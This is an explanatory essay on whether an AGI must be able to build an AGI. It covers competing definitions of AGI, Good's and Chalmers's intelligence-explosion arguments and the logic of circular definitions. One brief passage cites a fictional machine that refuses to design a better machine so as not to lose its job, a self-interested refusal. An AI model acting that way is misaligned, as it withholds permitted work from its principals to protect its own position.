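# Must an AGI Be Able to Build an AGI, and Can a Machine Solve Tasks Without Understanding Them?

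## What is meant by AGI, solving and understanding

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system whose abilities are about as broad as a person's. Most computer programs have one use. A chess program cannot draft a letter, whereas a person can learn to play chess, write letters and do many other things. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. Researchers still disagree about how broad and how good a system's abilities must be for it to count as AGI.

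If people succeed in building an AGI, then building one is among the things people can do, and a machine that matches people would seem to need that ability too. A hypothetical system could do every office job in a large insurance company, including settling claims, drafting contracts, keeping the books and repairing the company's software, yet be unable to build another system with the same range, however long it worked. Someone who defines AGI by breadth of work would probably still call this system an AGI, but someone who requires an AGI to do everything people can do might not.

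A separate question is whether a machine can solve tasks without understanding them. A program could give the product of any two whole numbers from 0 to 999 by looking it up in a table of all one million products, which its author had worked out beforehand. The program would never make a mistake on these products, but it would do no multiplying. It would have no answer for 1,000 times 7, which a child who understood multiplication would find easier than most of the products in the table.

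Solving a task means producing a correct result by any method, so the table program solves every problem in its range. Understanding is harder to define. People attribute it to someone who grasps why a result is correct, but philosophers disagree about what it is.

### Kinds of AGI definition

Some definitions of AGI are based on paid work. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition does not mention building AI. AI research is economically valuable, but because the definition says "most", a system could fail at AI research and still qualify if it did nearly everything else. *Our principles*, by the company's chief executive (Altman, 2026), restates OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity but does not define AGI.

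The computer scientist Andrew Ng has turned the same idea into a test. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) proposes that a judge design several days of remote work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls. The computer isn't told beforehand what the job will be, and it passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. Ng does not mention building AI either, though a judge could choose it under the rules. He also offers, as a reasonable definition, AI that can do *any* intellectual task a human can. A good part of the dispute about whether an AGI must be able to build one is about the difference between "most" and "any".

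Other researchers prefer a scale to a single threshold. *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), grades systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. The levels run from "Emerging", about equal to an unskilled human, to "Superhuman", better than all humans. Morris and colleagues consider "Competent AGI" closest to what most people have meant by the term. A system at that level performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. In 2023 they rated ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI" and found no public system at the competent level.

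They require that an AGI can learn new skills, but not that it can build AI. They mention recursive self-improvement, in which each improved version of a system improves itself again, only in a list of dangers that some people speculate about. They also want to define AGI by what a system can do rather than how it does it, and they conclude that AGI systems "need not necessarily think or understand in a human-like way". So on their account, we could know that a machine is an AGI without knowing whether it understands.

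A third approach borrows from the psychology of human intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its mental skills. The paper makes this definition precise with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists drew from more than a century of test results. Ten abilities count for 10% each, including general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory and long-term storage of new memories. A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, scored 27%, and its 2025 successor GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage.

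The ten abilities do not include building AI, which is unsurprising because most well-educated adults could not do it. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Recursive AI", for a system that carries out all of AI research and development alone and so creates markedly more advanced systems. They list it among types of AI that "can arrive before or after AGI".

Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, similarly propose testing systems on ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, and comparing the results with those of a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They too leave out building AI, and they judge a system by what it accomplishes, whatever the mechanism. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition based on the well-educated adult leaves open whether performing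 well when prompted is enough. This would matter for building an AGI, which is presumably long work in which nobody supplies the next prompt.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had. Chollet objects to measuring skill instead. He argues that with unlimited training data or unlimited built-in knowledge, developers can get a system to any level of skill at a task. The multiplication table is an extreme case of this. He concludes that skill at a given task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to acquire skills across a broad range.

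Chollet's definition doesn't include the ability to build AI, but his remark about chess programs is relevant to it. He holds that when a program plays chess well, the intelligence on display is that of the researchers who created it, and that people mistakenly attribute the process of creating the program to the program itself. On that view, creating a system is better evidence of intelligence than anything the finished system does when playing chess.

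A few schemes include the making of AI in their levels. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) has a scale whose "AGI" level requires sustained self-improvement, without human help, across varied sets of tests.

Improving oneself is close to building another system from nothing, though not quite the same. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024), by contrast, describes three levels of AGI, and a system at the middle level can replace humans at many tasks but its creation "inevitably still requires human efforts". Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, tries to avoid the word AGI and would rather watch for AI systems that could keep themselves going if every human died.

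### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Asking whether an AGI *must* be able to build an AGI means asking whether this ability is a necessary condition for being an AGI. A condition is necessary if nothing qualifies without meeting it, and sufficient if everything that meets it qualifies. Being a mammal is necessary for being a dog but not sufficient, since cats are also mammals. Being a poodle is sufficient for being a dog but not necessary, since there are other breeds.

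Under the creation test, a system counts as an AGI only if it can create an AGI. The converse is that any system that can create an AGI is itself an AGI. A person can hold either claim without the other. If the insurance system is an AGI, it is a counterexample to the creation test. A machine that could do AI research superbly and nothing else would be a counterexample to the converse if it succeeded in making an AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to leave room for both cases when they allow Recursive AI to come before or after AGI.

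According to Morris and colleagues, finding tasks that people can typically do and a system cannot shows that the system is not an AGI at a given level. Passing tests is weaker evidence that a system is an AGI, because there might always be another task that it would fail. They are willing to treat a system as an AGI "for practical purposes" if it passes most of a broad and growing set of tasks.

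If failing at one typical human task disqualifies a system, then AGI requires the ability to do all of them. This is in some tension with Morris and colleagues' expectation that the pass mark will be below 100%, because people are generally intelligent and also fail at things. In any case, most people cannot build AI, so their rule would not disqualify a system that failed at it. Anyone who defends the creation test needs a reason to single out this rare ability.

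### Language models and training

Most of the systems in the current dispute are language models. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train it to continue text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every word or part of a word that could come next.

Training automatically adjusts the network's weights until its outputs score well. Suppose the text runs "Paris is the capital of" and the next word is "France". If the network gave "France" a probability p, its penalty is −ln p, which is about 2.3 when p is 0.1 and about 0.1 when p is 0.9. The training program calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the penalty, then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, repeating this over an enormous quantity of text. Developers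 then usually train the model further to follow instructions and carry out tasks, by scoring its answers and adjusting the weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely.

Developers write a language model's training program and choose the text and the scoring. Training then produces the procedure by which the model answers questions, but this procedure is in the weights, where the developers cannot simply read it. So they can build a model without knowing how it works.

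The scores also don't depend on how a model produces its answers. A model that has stored the answers to a set of questions scores as well on them as one that works the answers out. No model is large enough to store an answer to every question anyone might ask, but part of its success could still come from stored answers. This is why Burnell and colleagues want testers to keep their questions private, and why Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions to see whether the score drops. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat success on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient for having solved the task it is meant to test.

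### Whether AGI already exists

Informed people disagreed in 2026 about whether anyone had already built an AGI. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would one day date the creation of AGI to about that time and perhaps to that model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said elsewhere. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes the remark and notes that Brockman gave no definition, test or threshold.

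Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, thinks AGI is still to come. He has moved his estimate forward to 2028 or 2029, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* in Tom's Guide. In an April interview, he had named continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the problems researchers still had to solve.

Test results have not ended the disagreement. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) presents a test in the spirit of Chollet's definition, in which a system must explore unfamiliar, abstract environments and infer the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning from one request to the next. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester. The foundation that runs the test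 still declined to call the model an AGI. It had said when it launched the test that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system was an AGI.

This disagreement is partly about facts, such as how well current systems learn from experience, and partly about what "AGI" means. Brockman could be right by the standard of most economically valuable work, even if the same model fell short of a well-educated adult's full range of abilities, including memory.

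### Why the two questions belong together

Both questions are about whether the tasks a system can perform are enough to determine what it is. The insurance system can perform many tasks, but the defender of the creation test also requires an AGI to be able to build another AGI. The multiplication program can solve every problem in its range, yet the doubter thinks it lacks understanding and doesn't regard understanding as just another task to perform.

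Alan Turing's test requires a machine to pass for a human in conversation. The philosopher Edward Feser, quoted by Briggs in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, objects that the test concerns what would lead people to judge a machine intelligent and ignores what would make it intelligent. Morris and colleagues reply, in effect, that what a machine can do is much easier to measure and matters more for its impact on the world. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, treat the choice between outcomes and human-like processes as one that reflects people's values, but add that whether the outcomes require the processes may be an empirical question. If so, a definition of AGI should not try to settle it.

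We can usually infer a person's general ability from their performance. Nobody is born knowing chess, as Chollet points out, so a strong human player must have acquired the skill through a general capacity to learn, which they could also apply to other things. A machine may have acquired its chess skill in another way, so playing well doesn't show that it has this general capacity. The same caution applies to a machine that builds an AGI.

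## The argument that an AGI must be able to build an AGI

The usual case for the creation test is an argument from human ability:

1. Humans can build an AGI.
2. An AGI can do whatever humans can do.
3. So an AGI can build an AGI.

Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, states the argument in one sentence: "If humans can write AGIs, and AGIs are at least as smart as humans ..." His paper is about the mathematics of AGIs that create other AGIs, and he uses the sentence to motivate a formal definition. He calls it a conviction and doesn't argue for it further.

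The two versions differ slightly, because the AGI in Alexander's one-sentence version is as *smart* as humans, while the AGI in the numbered version can *do* the same things as humans. A historian may be as smart as a programmer but unable to write a program. The one-sentence version therefore also needs the assumption that anyone smart enough can write an AGI.

The weak point of the numbered version is the word "humans", whose meaning varies. "Humans can see colour" means that nearly everyone can, "humans can run a mile in under four minutes" means that a few people can, and "humans can travel to the Moon" means that a very large organisation can send somebody there. The conclusion follows only if "humans" means the same thing in both premises. For example, a robot that matches the average person at athletics won't run a four-minute mile, even though humans can.

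### Good's machine and the average person

The statistician I. J. Good gave an early version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

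Good's conclusion is stronger than the creation test, which only requires a machine to build another AGI, but it follows from his definition. His ultraintelligent machine outdoes every person at every intellectual activity, so if any person can design an AGI, the machine can too. If the design takes a team, the machine would still be better than each member at their share of the thinking. Designing machines is one of the activities his definition covers, so a machine that surpassed everyone at everything except that wouldn't be ultraintelligent in his sense.

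Most people who talk about AGI have a lower standard in mind. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reconstructs the argument for an intelligence explosion with three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. An average human can't design an AGI, so a machine could reach the first level without being able to design one. The inference that holds for an ultraintelligent machine therefore fails for a machine that only reaches the first level.

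Neither author relies on the weaker machine to design anything. Good mentions a machine of ordinary human ability only in reply to B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building one because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agrees that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thinks it could probably be made ultraintelligent at double the cost.

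In Chalmers's argument, too, people take the step from AI to AI+. He expects people to build the first human-level AI with an "extendible method", one that they can easily improve, such as machine learning, and then to improve that method. Machines have to design their successors only after they are more intelligent than every human. So one of the leading philosophical arguments for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on the creation test.

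### Whether humans can build an AGI

The first premise is a forecast until someone builds an AGI. Chalmers supports it partly by arguing that the brain is a machine, that within centuries people will be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would be an AI. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was more likely than not by 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

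Greg Brockman thinks AGI is already here. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, also said in September 2026 that "AGI has arrived", according to AGI Society, which points out that researchers have no generally accepted test for it. Demis Hassabis believes AGI is still to come, and in December 2025 he thought it was five to ten years away, Tom's Guide reports.

This uncertainty weakens the argument less than one might expect. Nobody can apply the creation test until there is a candidate, and if people built that candidate and it is an AGI, then humans can build an AGI. Who those people are and what they had to work with matter more.

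No one builds a modern AI system alone. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, notes that better hardware requires people to mine key materials, build factories and the equipment inside them, and generate and distribute a great deal of energy. A new semiconductor plant costs billions of dollars. Developers also need text that millions of other people wrote and mathematics that others worked out long ago. *When Machines Improve Machines* says more generally that people build each new tool with an enormous stock of existing ones.

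François Chollet argued in an essay quoted by Mind Matters (2018) that a single human brain can't design an intelligence greater than itself, because none of the billions of people who have lived has done it. A participant in the online discussion *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* objects that this reasoning would count against solving any unsolved problem. In 1914, it would have implied that no single person could devise general relativity.

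The objection is a good one, since a record of failure doesn't prove that success is impossible. But the first premise is that a single person *can* build an AGI, which needs evidence, and so far there is none.

AI also now does some of the work of building AI. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic tries to track how much of its AI research its model, Claude, carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the results on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated closely with people on more than 90% of the measured work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

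Shirin Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that several AI companies are pursuing systems that could improve themselves with little or no human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point of this work as an AI that designs and develops its own successor, and adds, "We are not there yet".

If the first AGI comes out of a company that works like this, its existence will show that people and AI systems together can build an AGI, but not that people could have done so alone. It seems fair to say that Claude is a human product, like a computer or a library, and that people who use it are still the builders. But then an AGI under test should also be allowed to use whatever AI its makers had.

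### Which humans an AGI has to match

The second premise is that an AGI can do whatever humans can do. If this means whatever *any* human can do, an AGI has to equal the best physicist, the best novelist and the best chess player, which no person does. If it means whatever a *typical* human can do, an AGI doesn't have to be able to do AI research, because a typical human can't. And if it means whatever humanity can do together, a single AGI has to match all of civilisation, which is far more than the usual definitions require.

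Only humanity as a whole, or at least a large and well-equipped part of it, could plausibly build an AGI. But by most definitions, an AGI only has to match a single person. The argument seems convincing because readers can easily think of civilisation when reading the first premise and of a person when reading the second.

Nobody has built an AGI alone, and most people, at least as they are now, couldn't even help with the research. If general intelligence required the ability to build an AGI, no individual would have it, even though we got the idea of general intelligence from people.

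A defender could reply that the test is only for machines. It would then hold machines to a standard that no person meets. The defender would need a new reason for the test, because the original reason was that a machine should be able to do what we can do.

People on internet forums often make a broader version of this objection, arguing that a definition of general intelligence is bad if most humans would fail it. If an AGI must be able to do anything that any human can do, it needs the abilities of Einstein, among others. Someone who uses this definition may then say that AI is far from "human level", even though almost no human meets that standard. These writers would call a machine that equals the best humans at everything a superintelligence, and keep "AGI" for a machine with more ordinary abilities.

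Others on the same forums reply that exceptional people do nearly everything that makes human intelligence important, including science. They argue that a definition the average person meets describes machines that wouldn't change the world much, and that these aren't the machines people had in mind when they warned about AGI.

That is a good reason to have a word for exceptional machines, but it doesn't show that an ordinary person, who can learn a language, raise children and change careers, lacks general intelligence. The forum objection therefore succeeds against the creation test as a claim about individuals.

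One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* sets the bar in between. It defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, and judges that Claude Fable 5.2, a model from Anthropic, is "almost" there. Most people would fail this test, since few of us are experts in more than one or two things. But the definition uses the word "most", as OpenAI's charter does, so it doesn't require an AGI to be able to build an AGI either.

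### Groups of people and groups of AGIs

People build AI in large groups, so a defender of the argument might instead claim that a large group of AGIs could build an AGI. AI systems already work in large groups. According to Mint, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026.

In the essay that Mind Matters quotes, Chollet also wrote that civilisation as a whole, not any individual, would create superhuman AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of very capable AI, made a bolder reply in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The reply takes Chollet's claim to mean that human brains can build an AGI only if enough of them cooperate for long enough, with enough books, computers and other aids. It questions whether an AGI would need as many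 minds. An AGI might have a larger and faster mind than ours, and perhaps a special talent for programming, which there was no evolutionary pressure for humans to develop.

MIRI's evidence comes mostly from games. After playing against itself for three days, the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed all the knowledge of Go that people had built up. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves on an online forum, led by four chess masters. People share ideas slowly, through speech and writing, so a thousand brains don't do a thousand times the work of one. MIRI also sees little practical difference between one agent and a hundred that behave like a single agent with coherent goals.

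These examples refute the idea that a single mind can never outdo a crowd. However, Kasparov was the best player in the world, AlphaGo Zero was better than any human at its game, and the AGI that MIRI describes is also well beyond human ability. The reply therefore supports the argument as applied to machines like Good's, for which the inference already held, but gives it little support as applied to a machine at the level of an average person.

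Many machines at the average level might still be able to build an AGI together, but this isn't certain. A large human population includes rare experts and people with unusual talents, while a million copies of a system with an average gift for mathematics would include no brilliant mathematicians. Alexander, whose theorem limits what a lone AGI can create, suggests that people who want robust AGIs should perhaps make many different kinds, which could then create further AGIs together.

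Moving to groups also changes what the creation test measures. AGI Society gives the example of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI announced a solution at about the time that people were calling its GPT-6 Astra model an AGI. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. AGI Society warns that Astra can't necessarily do alone what several systems did together.

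The same caution applies to a group of AGIs that builds another. If we learned that 30,000 copies of a system, suitably organised, can build an AGI, that would be important, but it wouldn't show that any one copy can. Similarly, the Moon landings don't show that an engineer who worked on the rocket could have got there alone.

### Being able to learn the work

Another possible reply is that an AGI needs only the capacity to learn to build an AGI. Human AI researchers had to learn their skills too, and someone might say that general intelligence is the ability to work out how to do things that one can't yet do. This fits well with Chollet's definition. It also gives a fairer comparison, in which the machine and the person both get suitable training before the test.

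Many more people pass on this version. Someone who knows nothing about neural networks today could learn to check data, test software or run experiments. It's much less clear how many could learn to do the hardest parts of the research, or all the parts in one lifetime. If most people couldn't, this reply still implies that they lack general intelligence.

The replies about groups and about learning work better together:

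1. Enough people, each with training for one job, can build an AGI.
2. An AGI can learn any job that a person can learn.
3. So enough AGIs, each with training for one job, can build an AGI.

This version is much better because its first premise describes how people really build AI, and nobody has to master the whole project to count as generally intelligent. But "a person" in the second premise brings back the old question. If it means any person at all, an AGI must be able to learn the job of the most gifted researcher in the field, which is close to Good's standard.

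If an AGI is a machine that can do what a typical person can, it could probably learn most of the jobs in an AI company. Whether it could build an AGI then depends on whether the company could build one without its most gifted researchers. Perhaps the company could, given more time and more experiments, but as far as anyone knows, none has tried.

### Lacking the ability and lacking the opportunity

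A system might also be able to build an AGI and never do so. A first-rate AI researcher on a desert island still has her ability, but she won't build any AI systems because she has no computers.

Chalmers assumes that someone with the capacity to do something will do it if they are sufficiently motivated and their circumstances are reasonably favourable. A "defeater", in his terms, is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a disaster or a shortage of resources. Motivational defeaters include disinclination, where the system doesn't want to create a successor, and active prevention, as when a government forbids the work.

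Good mentions a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better machine because it doesn't want to lose its job. In Chalmers's terms, this is a motivational defeater. The machine would pass the creation test because it could have designed the better machine if it had wanted to. An AGI trained to refuse such work would also pass, as long as it still had the ability. Testers who only waited to see whether a system produced an AGI would wrongly fail both machines.

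The distinction doesn't answer the objection to the test about people. Most of us have neither the chips nor the inclination to build an AGI, and we wouldn't know how even if we had both. We lack the ability, or at least would need a long education to get it.

It's sometimes hard to say whether someone with a sound plan but no money lacks the ability to build an AGI. I. J. Good thought that people with a hundred billion dollars might be able to simulate every neuron in a human brain, at ten dollars for each artificial neuron, but he doubted that anyone would put up even a small part of the money. Chalmers admits that the boundary of ability is blurry and that resource limits could fall on either side. This doesn't matter much for his purposes, because he is asking what will happen, and a lack of money will stop a project whether or not we call it a lack of ability.

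The result of the creation test depends heavily on the circumstances allowed. Almost anyone can build an AGI if they have a few data centres and a thousand expert colleagues to do the work, but nobody can if they must make the advanced chips by hand. A defender of the test therefore has to say beforehand which circumstances count as reasonably favourable. The natural answer is whatever human builders have, which includes money, chips, electricity, published research and colleagues. But if colleagues are allowed, the test is again testing a group.

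### Whether more intelligent systems are better designers

Alexander's version of the argument depends on a link between being smart and being able to design an AGI. Chalmers calls his version of this link the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

Suppose people have an intelligence of 100 on some scale and the best system they can design has 110. If the thesis is true, the new system can design one with at least 121, which can design one with at least 133, and so on without limit. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the series levels off at a little over 121 and there is no explosion.

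The creation test requires less than this. In Chalmers's notation, G(x) is how much of some ability a system x has, and G′(x) is the highest G of any system x can create. Let *t* be the level of G at which a system counts as an AGI. The creation test is the claim that, for every system x, if G(x) is at least *t*, then G′(x) is also at least *t*.

Suppose human builders are at or below *t* and can create a system at *t*. If a system with more G never had less G′, every AGI would be at least as good a designer as those builders, and the creation test would be true. G′ wouldn't have to rise in proportion to G, or even by much.

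This argument can fail in two ways. The builders may be above *t*, as gifted researchers are if *t* is the level of an average human. Or G′ may not rise with G. Chalmers concedes the second possibility in a list of ways his thesis might be false, writing that "systems that are more intelligent need not be better designers". He adds that abilities that go together in humans may not do so in machines.

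He allows that a system far below human level overall might be able to improve itself or design better systems, and so begin to progress towards superintelligence. Such a system could eventually lead to an AGI without being one, so a system could have either general intelligence or the ability to design better systems without having the other.

To show that they usually go together, he compares Alan Turing with an average human. He says a relatively small difference in design capacity was enough to produce a computer rather than nothing of importance. One of Thorstad's two objections is that the example comes from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the same returns will continue.

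It also conflates intelligence with design capacity. Thorstad thinks that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. He names none of them, but the claim is easy to believe. He also doubts that the difference in design capacity was small, since Turing's achievements are evidence that it was large.

The first objection mostly concerns the intelligence explosion. To show how returns can fall, Thorstad cites a finding that research productivity in semiconductors dropped eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so chipmakers needed vastly more labour and money to keep up their rate of progress. Falling returns are a smaller problem for the creation test, because a machine that only has to build another AGI needn't keep finding improvements. The second objection applies directly to the test. If a person can be more intelligent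 than Turing but unable to do what he did, then a machine can be at least as smart as its makers but unable to do what they did.

In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers repeats a parody that a teacher put to him at a talk in Berkeley. A superteacher is someone we have taught to teach better than every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone would believe this. A teacher who is 10% better than another doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and pupils' brains have limits.

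Chalmers thinks a defender could argue that designing AI is different, but he takes the comparison seriously. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper concentrated on the proportionality thesis, which he thought might largely determine whether his argument succeeded.

The AI models of 2026 give some evidence about whether the two go together in machines. Claude's share of the research at Anthropic rose from almost nothing to about a quarter in six months, while the company's models also improved at many other things. But One Useful Thing points out that AI developers have concentrated on coding, which is a large part of AI research. The abilities may have risen together because the developers worked on both. A developer with other priorities might build something like the insurance system.

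## Why the requirement is circular as a definition

A definition is circular when it uses the term it defines. The creation test does this when used to define AGI, since it requires an AGI to be able to create an AGI. People who don't yet know what an AGI is can't apply the test, because they wouldn't recognise a successful creation.

By itself, the test is only a necessary condition. If we add its converse, we get a complete definition:

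*x is an AGI if and only if x can make some y that is an AGI.*

This can be called the pure definition because its only standard is making AGIs. Hardly anyone would propose it as it stands, but examining it helps show how much the creation test can settle on its own.

Circularity isn't always a fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on definitions, gives the example of powers in arithmetic:

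m⁰ = 1

mⁿ⁺¹ = mⁿ × m

The second line uses powers to define powers, but we can still use it to work out 2³. We multiply 2² by 2, and finding 2² takes us back to 2¹ and then to 2⁰, which the first line gives as 1. The first line is a base clause, a part of the definition that does not use the defined term, and the pure definition of AGI does not have one.

Some circular definitions work without one. Another example in the same entry amounts to defining G so that 0 is a G if and only if 0 or 1 is a G, 1 is a G if and only if neither is, and nothing else is a G. Of the four ways to assign G to the two numbers, three contradict the definition. If neither number were a G, for instance, 1 would have to be one. The only consistent answer is that 0 is a G and 1 isn't. So whether the pure definition has a problem depends on how many answers are consistent with it.

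### Two answers that both fit

To check a proposed collection of AGIs, we substitute it for "an AGI" on the right-hand side of the definition and work out which systems can build a member of it. If these are exactly the systems in the collection, it satisfies the definition and is called a fixed point.

Suppose there are only five machines. A calculator makes nothing. A self-copying program makes only itself, if we count an exact copy as the same system. H makes M, M makes N, and N makes nothing.

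If we assume that nothing is an AGI, then no machine can build one, so no machine qualifies as an AGI. This result matches the assumption, so the assumption is consistent with the definition. Repeating the step never adds a machine.

If we start by assuming that all five are AGIs, the calculator and N drop out first because they make nothing. M drops out next because it makes only N, and then H drops out because it makes only M. The self-copier stays because it can always make a member of the collection, namely itself.

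"Nothing" and "only the self-copier" are therefore fixed points. They are the only ones, because the calculator and N can't belong to any fixed point, which rules out M and then H and leaves only the self-copier's status open.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on definitions considers it plausible to require that a definition fix the use of the defined term. It also describes a method, published by Padoa in 1900, for showing that a definition fails to do this by finding two interpretations that satisfy the definition and agree on everything except the defined term. The two fixed points are two such interpretations. The machines and what they can make are the same in both, but the self-copier is an AGI in only one.

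We could add a rule for choosing between the answers, but both options give bad results. The smallest fixed point is always the empty collection, so if we always chose it, nobody could ever build an AGI. If we chose the largest, the self-copier would be the only AGI of the five, which is absurd because a self-copier can be a few lines of code with no other use. H would not count as an AGI under either rule, even if it could do all the work of the insurance company and had designed M from scratch, because M's product, N, makes nothing.

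Dropping the converse doesn't help H. If being able to make an AGI is only a necessary condition for being one, every AGI must still be able to make an AGI, which must be able to make one too. Any system that meets this requirement begins a line of products that goes on forever or loops back on itself. In the example, only the self-copier begins such a line.

### Revising a guess

The logicians Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap defended circular definitions in a 1993 book, *The Revision Theory of Truth*. Orilia and Varzi summarise its central idea in *Truth and Circular Definitions*. An ordinary definition provides a rule for applying a term, whereas a circular one provides a rule for revising a guess about what the term applies to. We start with any guess, use the definition to get a new one, and repeat. Whether the term applies to a thing depends on the results of this process across all possible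 starting guesses.

The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with a made-up term, G. Someone is a G if he is Socrates, or if he is Plato and a G, or if he is Aristotle and not a G. Whatever we first guess, Socrates is a G after the first revision and remains one. Plato keeps the status we first gave him. Aristotle's status changes at every revision.

Here is the same procedure for the five machines, from three different guesses:

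| First guess | After one revision | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| All five | M, H, self-copier | H, self-copier | Self-copier |
| N only | M | H | Nothing |

Each of the five machines can be in or out of the first guess, so there are 32 possible first guesses. Whichever one we start from, the calculator, N, M and H are out by the third revision and stay out. Under revision theory, these four are therefore definitely not AGIs. The self-copier behaves like Plato. It always keeps the status it had in the first guess, which is in for 16 of the guesses and out for the other 16.

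The sentence "This sentence is true" behaves in the same way. If we suppose that it's true, it follows that it's true, and if we suppose that it's false, it follows that it's false, so revision never changes either supposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1995) points out that the theory gives no verdict here, which is different from a verdict that the sentence is neither true nor false. Similarly, the pure definition doesn't settle whether the self-copier is an AGI, and we can't conclude from this that it's a borderline AGI or half an AGI.

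Revision can also reveal instability that a list of fixed points doesn't show. Suppose P can make only Q, and Q can make only P. A fixed point must include both or neither. But if we first guess that P alone is an AGI, the next guess is Q alone, then P alone again, and so on forever. Gupta, in *Finite Circular Definitions*, calls a guess reflexive if it comes back after some number of revisions. A fixed point is reflexive because it comes back after one revision, while the guess "P alone" comes back after two.

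So the pure definition has a meaning and gives some definite verdicts, but this is a weak defence of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the main motivation for revision theory is descriptive. Its supporters argue that concepts we already use, such as truth, are circular, and that this explains their odd behaviour. But "AGI" is a technical term that researchers can define as they like, so they don't have to accept a circular definition. Orilia and Varzi also quote Gupta and Belnap's view that we should judge a definition only by how well it captures the notion in question. The pure definition does badly by that standard, since it excludes H whatever H can do and can't exclude a trivial self-copier.

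### Undetermined and contradictory definitions

Having two answers is a different fault from having none. "This sentence is not true" has none, because it would be untrue if it were true, and true if it were untrue. Adding a "not" to the pure definition produces the same problem:

*x is an AGI if and only if x can make some y that is not an AGI.*

Under the altered definition, the calculator and N still don't qualify, because they make nothing. M now qualifies, because it makes N, which isn't an AGI. H doesn't qualify, because its only product, M, is an AGI. The self-copier leads to a contradiction. If it is an AGI, then its only product is an AGI, so it isn't one. If it isn't an AGI, then it makes something that isn't an AGI, so it is one. The pure definition can never lead to a contradiction like this, because "nothing is an AGI" always satisfies it.

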